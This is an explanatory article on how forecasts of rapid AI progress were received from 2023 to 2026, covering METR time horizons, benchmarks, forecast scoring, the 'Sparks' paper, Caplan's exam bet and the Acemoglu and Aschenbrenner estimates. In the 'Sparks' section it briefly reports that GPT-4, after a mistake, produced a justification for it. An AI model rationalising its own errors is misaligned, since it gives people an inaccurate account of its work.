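# How claims and forecasts of rapid AI progress were received, 2023 to 2026

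## What was in dispute and how forecasts can be checked

Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies, forecasters and researchers made many public predictions about how soon machines would take over intellectual work. Some concerned programming, and others concerned office jobs in general or the arrival of systems as good as human experts. Most of the systems in question were large language models, which developers train to predict text, using enormous quantities of it, and then train further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Many economists, commentators and members of the public doubted the predictions, in whole or in part. People on both sides often failed to distinguish between what AI systems can do, how far firms use them profitably, and how fast they change work.

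A quarrel in May 2026 shows the confusion. METR, a small Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had tried to measure Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The newsletter Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described a weekend of excitement online. A few days earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) had estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. The Decoder noted that Clark's evidence included METR's earlier measurements.

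Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's claims, saw little reason for alarm in the new figure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he pointed out that the tasks were all software work and that success half the time is a low bar. Nothing in the result implied that Mythos could, for example, watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. Marcus had older complaints about how METR builds its chart, but he set them aside for the sake of argument and agreed that the model was very good at coding. The two men hardly disputed the number itself, but they disagreed about how much could be concluded from it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, had already called METR's chart "a Rorschach test for AI".

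### What a skeptic may deny

Someone who doubts that AI can do a given job may be denying any of these claims:

1. The system can do the task at all.
2. It does the task reliably.
3. It does the task outside tests, on the data and in the conditions of a real workplace.
4. The work is worth more than it costs, counting the cost of checking it and of paying for mistakes.
5. It will soon change how many people hold the job.

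The list runs only roughly from easier to harder to establish. For example, a firm can cut staff because it expects AI to work, even if the AI doesn't work yet.

Agents can be less reliable than their ability suggests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares scoring that gives credit if any of several attempts succeeds with scoring that gives credit only if all of them do. An agent with an even chance on each of four independent attempts scores 94% on the first measure and 6% on the second. Real attempts are not independent, and a model may solve the same half of the tasks every time, which is much more useful than having an even chance on every task. Across the models in that study, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy.

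Radiology is the best case for the other gaps because the prediction is old enough to judge. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Hinton as saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about the task of diagnosis, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice about careers, which was not.

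Hinton's forecast was fairly accurate about the task of reading images. According to Knowable Magazine, software now matches or exceeds physicians at it. Deena Mousa is more guarded in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, writing that most models answer one question about one kind of image, and that their performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. An earlier generation of software also did worse in clinics than in trials. In trials during the 1990s, it helped doctors find breast cancers. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms, although a study of 43 clinics had already found that those adopting it did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

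Cost and liability were also obstacles. Mousa reports that malpractice insurers commonly refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed, and without cover a hospital can't afford to let software sign the report. American programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and average pay that year was $520,000 according to Mousa and $571,000 according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. One reason the jobs have lasted is that reading images took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a study of three hospitals. Hinton has since conceded, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, that in making the remark he focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change.

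Hinton was therefore broadly right about ability and wrong about employment, at least in the United States. The employment result doesn't hold everywhere, however. In *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, Gong, Li and Liu (2026) studied iKang, a Chinese chain of more than 150 preventive clinics that interprets 7 to 8 million images a year. iKang gave the first round of reading to AI and ended up with fewer radiologists.

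### Benchmarks, time horizons and verifiable tasks

Most evidence about AI ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to compare AI systems. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, consists of freelance projects that professionals have already completed. In one of them, a client wants a 3D model and realistic renders of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Human judges compare the AI's version with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% less than eight months later. Scores depend heavily on who does the judging. An automated judge gave the model GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while humans gave it 6.3%. Even a high score would leave questions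 open, because tasks in benchmarks like this one are well defined and self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, while the work in most jobs is not.

A time horizon expresses a model's benchmark results as a length of time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long each takes. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two hours has a time horizon of two hours, even if it finishes them in minutes. People watched METR's chart of time horizons closely because they had been doubling every few months.

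Marcus objected to measuring horizons at 50% reliability, but the higher reliability that many employers would want is the hardest to measure. According to METR (2026), a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones among them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That holds reasonably well in programming, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the Remote Labor Index.

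The third term is "verifiable task", a task whose result a computer can check automatically. Writing a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, is one example, because a computer can run thousands of test programs through it and check that they work correctly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why such work suits AI. The developer can train the model on the automatic check, and the model can use the check while it works, correcting its errors until the tests pass, so a foolish mistake rarely ruins the result. Redwood Research roughly estimated in 2026 that time horizons on easily checked software tasks needing few new ideas were about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks.

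Messy tasks have unclear goals, slow feedback and no automatic check. The writer Benjamin Todd gives the example of getting a shelf put up, which requires someone to decide where it goes, choose a design, hire a contractor, agree on a price and look over the result. Todd nonetheless expects longer horizons to bring AI into work of this sort. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It found a clear speed-up on three of four measures, but those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. One of the main questions in the dispute is whether skill at verifiable tasks carries over to messy ones. Clark's reading of the chart is much better if it does, while Marcus's is much better if it doesn't.

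### Scoring a forecast

Checking a forecast requires a date, a definition of the event, and a way of settling whether it happened. Few public predictions include all three. Marcus guessed that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. His guess was specific, but the Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 results don't include Mythos Preview. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5, scored 15.8%. If it could stand in for Mythos, the looser guess would be right and the tighter one wrong. Clark's forecast has a date, a probability and a definition, but it defines the event as a system that "could plausibly" build its successor, and people will disagree about what is plausible.

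Forecasts given as probabilities are often graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Redwood Research put full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, against Clark's 60%. If both forecasts are treated as covering the same event, Clark would score 0.16 and Redwood Research about 0.49 if it happens. If it doesn't, Clark would score 0.36 and Redwood Research about 0.09.

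One result rarely settles who is the better forecaster. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025 (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). Their Brier score on that question is 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. But events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so it takes many questions to tell whether forecasters judged poorly or were just unlucky.

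Definitions cause the most trouble with AGI, or artificial general intelligence. The term means roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, but some authors require it to do only most of what a skilled person can, while others require it to match top experts in virtually everything. Even one person's forecasts may not be comparable. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the AGI forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known forecaster, back to 2018. It discloses that the 2018 entry comes from a question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence, a 2020 entry from a remark about a "point of no return", and a 2023 entry from an estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The world could pass one of these points years before another.

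Then there is the matter of which year to quote. A timeline is really a spread of probabilities over many years. Suppose a forecaster believes the following about AGI, looking ahead from the start of 2026:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15% | 15% |
| 2027 | 25% | 40% |
| 2028 | 12% | 52% |
| 2029 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 20% | 80% |
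| Later or never | 20% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median, the point at which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2028. A newspaper that reports "expert predicts AGI in 2027" gives only the mode and omits the forecaster's view that AGI would probably *not* arrive by the end of 2027. If AGI has not arrived by then, the forecaster's Brier score for that date is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would receive.

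If 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI, the forecaster rescales the remaining 60% to 100%. If the 20% for 2030 to 2035 is spread evenly over those years, the median moves from 2028 to the end of 2032. A journalist could then truthfully write a headline about a delay of more than four years, although the forecaster has learned only that two years went by without AGI.

A scenario tells one possible course of events in detail, and the detail makes it less likely to come true as told. If a story has ten independent events, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the 2025 scenario AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague stories are safer, but specific ones give people something to test. Several newspapers took the scenario's year as a confident prediction, although according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for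 AGI at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

### Why doubt had a good record by 2022

Before 2022, promises about what AI would do by a certain date usually failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. IBM promoted Watson, the system that won a quiz show in 2011, as a revolution in medicine and later sold the business in parts. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year; three years later it had none. Six years after Hinton's remark, there was little evidence that AI had replaced any radiologists.

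Doubters also had a habit that made their claims hard to check, which historians of the field call the AI effect. Once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. Chess is the usual example. Before a computer beat the world champion in 1997, many people thought the game demanded real thought, and afterwards they called it mere calculation. A skeptic who changes the standard after each success can never be proved wrong. There were also signs that caution could mislead. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that both he and the forecasting crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, benchmarks of competition mathematics and of general academic knowledge.

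Sociologists who study expectations see a forecast as partly a bid for resources. In their account, it attracts money and attention, rivals feel they must match it, and the resulting spending can help bring about what was promised or leave a bubble. Clark helped found a company that gains if investors believe in rapid progress. Marcus has written books on the field's failings and has also founded AI companies. These interests don't make either man's claims false, but they are a reason to check those claims against later results.

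Two skeptical texts from this period came up repeatedly in the later debate. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the drawbacks of ever larger language models. It discusses the energy that training uses and the prejudices in web text, which nobody can document at such a scale. It also warns that readers may mistake fluent output for the considered statement of someone accountable for it.

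The argument about ability takes up only a small part of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots." The paper argues that language pairs form with meaning but the training data contain only form, so a model has no access to meaning. The word "parrot" refers to how the paper thinks a model works, by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine. This is a claim about understanding, and it doesn't specify which tasks models will fail. The paper says a large enough model might "cheat its way through" tests of comprehension, so a high benchmark score doesn't refute its argument. But people who later used "stochastic parrot" to mean that the systems could do little of use were making a claim about capability, which can be checked. The paper also defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, so its argument applies less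 directly to later systems whose developers also trained them on whether their code ran or their answer was correct.

Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) is closer to a forecast. Marcus argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on masses of data, suits jobs where rough results will do, such as tagging photos, but fails unpredictably on cases unlike its training data. Marcus was criticizing scaling, the hope that more data and bigger networks would be enough. Researchers had found that networks predict words better as they grow, but Marcus objected that predicting words is not comprehension, that such trends are only observations and may stop holding, and that gains in truthfulness and common sense were already faltering. Marcus proposed combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI, and cited a 2021 contest at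 the dungeon game NetHack in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural entry by three to one.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. No progress short of AGI could count against that claim. Many readers took the title to mean that progress was about to stall, but the essay doesn't say by when. Its examples were easier to test, because anyone could give the same prompts to a later model. One prompt described a very thirsty person who had poured a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

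## 2023: GPT-4 and the first changes of mind

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor of GPT-3, on November 30, 2022, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on March 14, 2023. Many people first noticed the progress through exam results. In January, Blackman (2023) reported in *Can GPT Pass the Multistate Bar Exam?* that two of his co-authors had tried GPT-3.5, a close relative of the first ChatGPT, on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. It got 50.3% right, about twice the score expected from guessing. Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023) found in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics* that ChatGPT ranked in the 91st percentile for microeconomics and the 99th for macroeconomics among students finishing an introductory course. In *On overexcitable children*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted Bill Gates, who had watched OpenAI's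 model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice biology questions correctly and called it the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface.

Exams designed for people can mislead when a machine takes them. Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher who greatly admired GPT-4, made this point in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). GPT-4 had passed mock interviews for programming jobs, and on Amazon's it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers don't check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because people nearly always do.

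### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023, after months of access to an early version of GPT-4, Bubeck and his colleagues published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence," a 155-page paper that called the model an early and incomplete form of AGI. They used "AGI" to mean a system with broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above the human level.

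Bubeck's team set aside the usual benchmarks because they were too easy for GPT-4 and its training data might have included the answers. Google had hidden a code in one large set of test questions so that researchers could detect whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. The team therefore made up tasks that they thought nobody had put online, and judged the answers themselves.

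One task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on top, which gave a flat surface for the bottle and the nail. Another was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use for diagrams. The drawing was crude, but it had the right parts. When the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore the unicorn, it put the horn back. Bubeck took this as evidence that the model had the concept of a unicorn, since he was sure it could not have copied the drawing.

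Marcus replied that nobody could know, because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data and outsiders couldn't tell whether a problem was already in it. He and Bubeck agreed that GPT-4 might have memorized the benchmarks, but Bubeck thought that inventing odd tasks got around the problem, while Marcus thought that only access to the data would. Marcus's objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. Bubeck's team also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and the model only had to add the rhyme, since the proof is in many textbooks. It is harder to explain by copying how the model restored the missing horn in the unicorn drawing.

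The reliance on chosen examples was a separate weakness, because impressive answers can show that a system *sometimes* does something, but not how often. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, admitted in a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times that the behavior was "not always consistent". Outsiders couldn't measure the rate either, because the public version was, according to Microsoft, less powerful than the one its researchers had used. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of using the research paper format for publicity, and noted that the authors called their own approach subjective and informal. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper described interesting phenomena and then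 made "really over-the-top claims".

Bubeck acknowledged some of the model's limits. When asked which digit to change in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 to reach a different total, GPT-4 picked one more or less at random instead of trying the options. After making a mistake, it produced a justification for it. He concluded that it could not plan ahead, an ability that his own team's definition of AGI requires. In other places he overstated its ability. He called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding", but two years later METR measured the original GPT-4's time horizon on software tasks at only about five minutes.

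Bubeck was more cautious about mathematics. GPT-4 could not prove theorems that people didn't already know how to prove, and he said a model that could would settle the matter. He thought such a model was plausible but not certain. He imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. He wondered whether the proof would be what mathematicians wanted if no human could understand its ideas.

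### The Chomsky essay

Six days before GPT-4's release, the New York Times published *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay by two linguists and an AI director at a technology company. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that programs like ChatGPT have defects that no amount of data can remove. A child learns a grammar from very little evidence, they wrote, while the programs need enormous quantities of text and find only patterns in it. They also argued that intelligence requires explanation as well as prediction. Saying that a dropped apple will fall is a prediction, while an explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They held that machine learning cannot supply such explanations, because they involve what could and could not be the case. They allowed that the programs might help with computer programming or with rhymes for light verse.

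Several of their claims were concrete enough to check:

- **A sentence.** They suggested that a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with similar sentences. They reported no test of this. GPT-4 and later models read the sentence correctly.
- **What-if questions.** Within a month GPT-4 faced one on an economics exam. It had to work out how large a population must be before the costs of acting against a pandemic, in lost quality of life, exceed the years of life saved. It set up the comparison, found the answer of 80 million and received full marks.
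- **Impossible languages.** The authors wrote that the programs learn languages no human could acquire as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained small models on English and on versions of English altered by unnatural rules, such as shuffled word order. The models learned real English more efficiently.
- **Moral opinions.** Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to make Mars habitable, and it refused to take a side. The authors saw the indifference of something without intelligence. But they also wrote that its programmers had restricted it on controversial subjects, and a refusal that developers built in is poor evidence of what a model is able to do.

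These results count against the essay's claims about capability, but they don't show that a language model learns or understands as a person does. One reader of Aaronson's blog argued that this was Chomsky's real concern, and that he meant such systems will teach us little about human language, however useful they become. That may be right, but the essay also ended with a charge of "linguistic incompetence", which anyone could test at the time by typing in a sentence.

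### Caplan's bet

On January 9, 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan published *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, which reported how ChatGPT did on his fall 2022 labor economics exam. Caplan is known for betting against dramatic predictions, and told the Guardian that he had won all 23 of his settled bets. A colleague had assured him that AI could already beat most of their students. Caplan expected a C−. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D on his scale, and he concluded that enthusiasts were picking out its best answers.

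Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, offered Caplan a bet, and *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) set out the terms. By January 30, 2029, Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, with one attempt at each, and grade them as he would a student's. Barnett would win $500 if the AI got an A or A− on at least five, and would otherwise lose $500, which he paid in advance. Barnett could appeal to another economist if he thought an exam was flawed or the grading unfair.

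Caplan argued from base rates, meaning how often things of a given kind have happened before. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. A reader objected in the comments that someone who always applies this rule will be right about 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters until it is too obvious to ignore.

GPT-4 took the same exam about two months later and scored 73, which was an A and would have been the fourth-best mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He concluded that "Base rates have clearly failed me." On Twitter he wrote that enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that "GPT-4 is the wolf".

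Caplan still suspected that GPT-4 might have trained on the model answers in his January post. Friends told him that its training data ended too early for that, but he also gave it an exam for a new course. He posted the result on April 3 in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023). GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. This was better evidence than anything in the "Sparks" paper, because a doubter with money at stake had written the questions, set the standard in advance and graded the answers.

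GPT-4's marks were still uneven, so an A from Caplan didn't mean that it had mastered undergraduate economics. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett ran the first exam separately and gave the model a 66. GPT-4 answered a question about credit markets correctly ("true") in Barnett's run but incorrectly ("false") in Caplan's. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester reported that the model scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his own final exams, after the older ChatGPT had scored zero.

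Caplan did not concede the bet because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The interviewer for The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) told him that an AI had already met the terms, but the bet required A's on five out of six exams, and GPT-4 had only two at that point. Caplan agreed that he would probably lose, and said that the economic effects would come sooner and be larger than he had thought. But he had expected very little, so even ten times as much might not be huge. He pointed out that telephones took about 80 years to provide reliable calls to Europe, and said he would be amazed if GPT transformed the economy within a few years.

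GPT-4 changed Caplan's mind about what AI could do and how soon, but much less about how fast it would change the economy. In a later bet, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he staked $5,000 against $1,000 that gross world product would neither quadruple from its 2024 level nor fall by half in any year up to 2044. Ignoring interest, those odds make sense only for someone who puts the combined chance of those outcomes below about 17%.

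### Hinton, Hofstadter and those who did not move

Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind received far more attention, partly because he resigned from Google to speak freely about the dangers. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and now thought AI was very close to doing so. According to MIT Sloan, he had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. He told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain but hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, so its way of learning might be better than ours. Identical copies of a model can also immediately share what each one learns.

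Geoffrey Hinton gave slightly different accounts of his old estimate. In March 2023 he said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 or less. By May he was saying he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as DW reported. His new estimate, reported in Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, was a tentative 5 to 20 years.

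In April 2025 Hinton gave a range of 4 to 19 years and saw a good chance of 10 or less. That range meant 2029 to 2044, a year later than the 2028 to 2043 implied by his 2023 range of 5 to 20 years, although PPC Land (2025) called the new estimate a significant acceleration. His large change of mind came in 2023, and AI researchers surveyed that autumn also moved their estimates earlier.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, started out more sceptical. In The Economist in June 2022 he described a "mind-boggling hollowness" in GPT-3, which had given serious answers to nonsense questions. A year later he told an interviewer that it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had always accepted that machines might one day rival people, but had thought this too distant to worry about. Then computers reached one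 supposedly unreachable goal after another, from chess and Go to translation and conversation. He now feared that AI would soon eclipse humanity. Asked what "soon" meant, he said that part of him thought five years, part 20, and part of him had no idea.

Neither man had run an experiment like Caplan's. Their statements deserve some weight because both had thought about minds and machines for decades and the new systems had shaken them, but Hinton's earlier forecast about radiologists shows that such experts can be wrong.

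Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared a Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks but drew the opposite conclusion. He called large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI, a phrase Marcus repeated approvingly in Communications of the ACM. LeCun gave a mathematical reason in a debate at New York University in March 2023. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time. If each step has a probability *e* of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of *n* steps stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one fatal error per thousand steps, an answer of 1,000 steps would be correct only about 37% of the time, and much longer ones would almost always fail.

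Bubeck's observation that GPT-4 defended its own mistakes is consistent with this argument. But the formula assumes that the model can never recover from an error. Developers trained later systems to check their work, and these systems could also run code and read the error messages. They often did recover, and completed tasks far longer than the formula would suggest. LeCun also disputed Hinton's fears on grounds that did not depend on rejecting Hinton's dates. In AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he predicted "a new renaissance for humanity" and rejected the idea that greater intelligence would lead machines to dominate people.

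Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," had made an argument about understanding, so an exam result gave her no reason to change her mind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had told people on January 1, 2023 to "calm down", saying that very powerful AI was not imminent. After GPT-4 came out, he repeated the advice and predicted valuable tools along with a lot of damaging misuse.

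### Exposure and job loss

Two estimates from the same month gave the public its first large figures for how much work AI could affect. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of around 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked people and GPT-4 to rate tasks from a government database of occupations. They counted a task as affected, or "exposed", if a language model or software built on one could at least halve the time a person takes to do it, with no loss of quality.

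Exposure in this sense is a poor guide to whether anyone will lose a job. If an accountant spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on exposed tasks and AI halves that time, the accountant saves five hours. The firm might then employ fewer accountants, take on more clients or do the accounts more thoroughly, depending on the demand for accounting. The ratings also left out the cost of the software, and the authors said they were not predicting when anyone would develop or adopt it.

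The other number came from Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, who estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. The estimate adds together parts of jobs, so four full-time jobs in which AI could do a quarter of the work count as one, although none of the four need disappear. Briggs and Kodnani expected AI to assist most exposed workers rather than replace them, and expected new occupations to appear. The BBC's headline was "AI could replace equivalent of 300 million jobs". Readers could easily take that for a forecast of mass unemployment, but such a forecast would have needed a date and an estimate of how many firms would adopt the technology and dismiss people as a result.

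### The pause letter

Public concern about AI rose sharply in 2023. On March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (quoted in Berlinski, *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*). Supporters read the letter as a warning, but Bender and her co-authors on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" read it largely as advertising. In a reply that month, they argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what the products could do and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers.

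Not everyone who doubted GPT-4's intelligence shared that reading. Marcus thought GPT-4 had little to do with AGI, yet he signed the letter. The day after the "Sparks" paper appeared, he had written that Microsoft and OpenAI were releasing powerful and unreliable systems, and that society should consider shutting the projects down if the companies would not open them to scrutiny.

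## 2024: doubts about returns and reports that progress had slowed

In the first half of 2024, two writers published forecasts that were unlikely to both come true. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired in April, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize that October, calculated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years.

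### Aschenbrenner's count

Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays from June 2024, extrapolated what he called effective compute. This is the amount of computation that goes into training a model, adjusted for how efficiently the developers use it, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation counts as a doubling. He measured it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The argument runs as follows:

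1. GPT-2, from 2019, had roughly the abilities of a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, those of a smart high-school student.
2. In those four years training computation grew by a factor of about 3,000 to 10,000, and better algorithms were worth another factor of 10 to 100.
3. Each of the two trends adds about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they multiply effective compute by ten each year, or by 10,000 in four years. Allowing for uncertainty, he expected between three and six orders of magnitude by 2027.
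4. Developers also gain from "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Turning raw text predictors into chatbots was one such gain, and turning chatbots into agents would be the next.
5. A second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would therefore produce systems able to do the work of an AI researcher, which could then speed up AI research itself.

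Steps 2 and 3 rest on quantities that outsiders can estimate. The school ages in step 1 are only an analogy, but the conclusion depends on them, because it assumes that the next 10,000-fold increase will add as much ability as the last one did. Aschenbrenner admitted that developers might run short of training text and would need new algorithms to get around this. His trend also required enormous spending, including a single trillion-dollar computing cluster by about 2030. He had a stake in being believed, because he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

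### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* calculates the gain in total factor productivity, which is the output a country gets from a given amount of labor and capital. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

For the first input, Acemoglu started from exposure ratings that Eloundou and colleagues had published in 2023, which rated about 20% of American work, weighted by wages, as exposed to AI. He then applied a finding from a study of computer vision, that only 23% of such work would be worth automating within ten years once firms had paid for the systems. That left 4.6% of tasks. For the second input, he averaged two experiments, one with customer support agents and one with people doing writing tasks, and got a 27% saving in labor costs. Labor is a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the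 total saving was 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over the decade. The first version of the paper, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) discussed in April, had 0.71%. Allowing for extra investment, he estimated that GDP would rise by 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn and whose results are easy to judge. He expected smaller gains on messier work, where a system has no objective measure of success to learn from.

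Changing the inputs shows how much depends on them:

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Ten-year productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Twice the saving | 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Both changes | 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% |

Of the inputs, the share of tasks has the most room to grow and the weakest support. Its support is weak because the 23% comes from image-recognition systems, which a firm often had to build for one purpose at high cost, while a language model can do many jobs with little setup. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* goes through the four channels by which AI could raise productivity in Acemoglu's own framework. His total comes mainly from doing existing tasks more cheaply and includes little for new products or for AI that speeds up research.

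Acemoglu's forecast also assumed that the technology would stay roughly as it was in 2023, while Aschenbrenner predicted that it would soon be very different. If Aschenbrenner was right, the formula Acemoglu used could still hold, but with inputs that nobody could have measured in 2024. By December 2026, neither forecast's deadline had passed.

### Where was the revenue?

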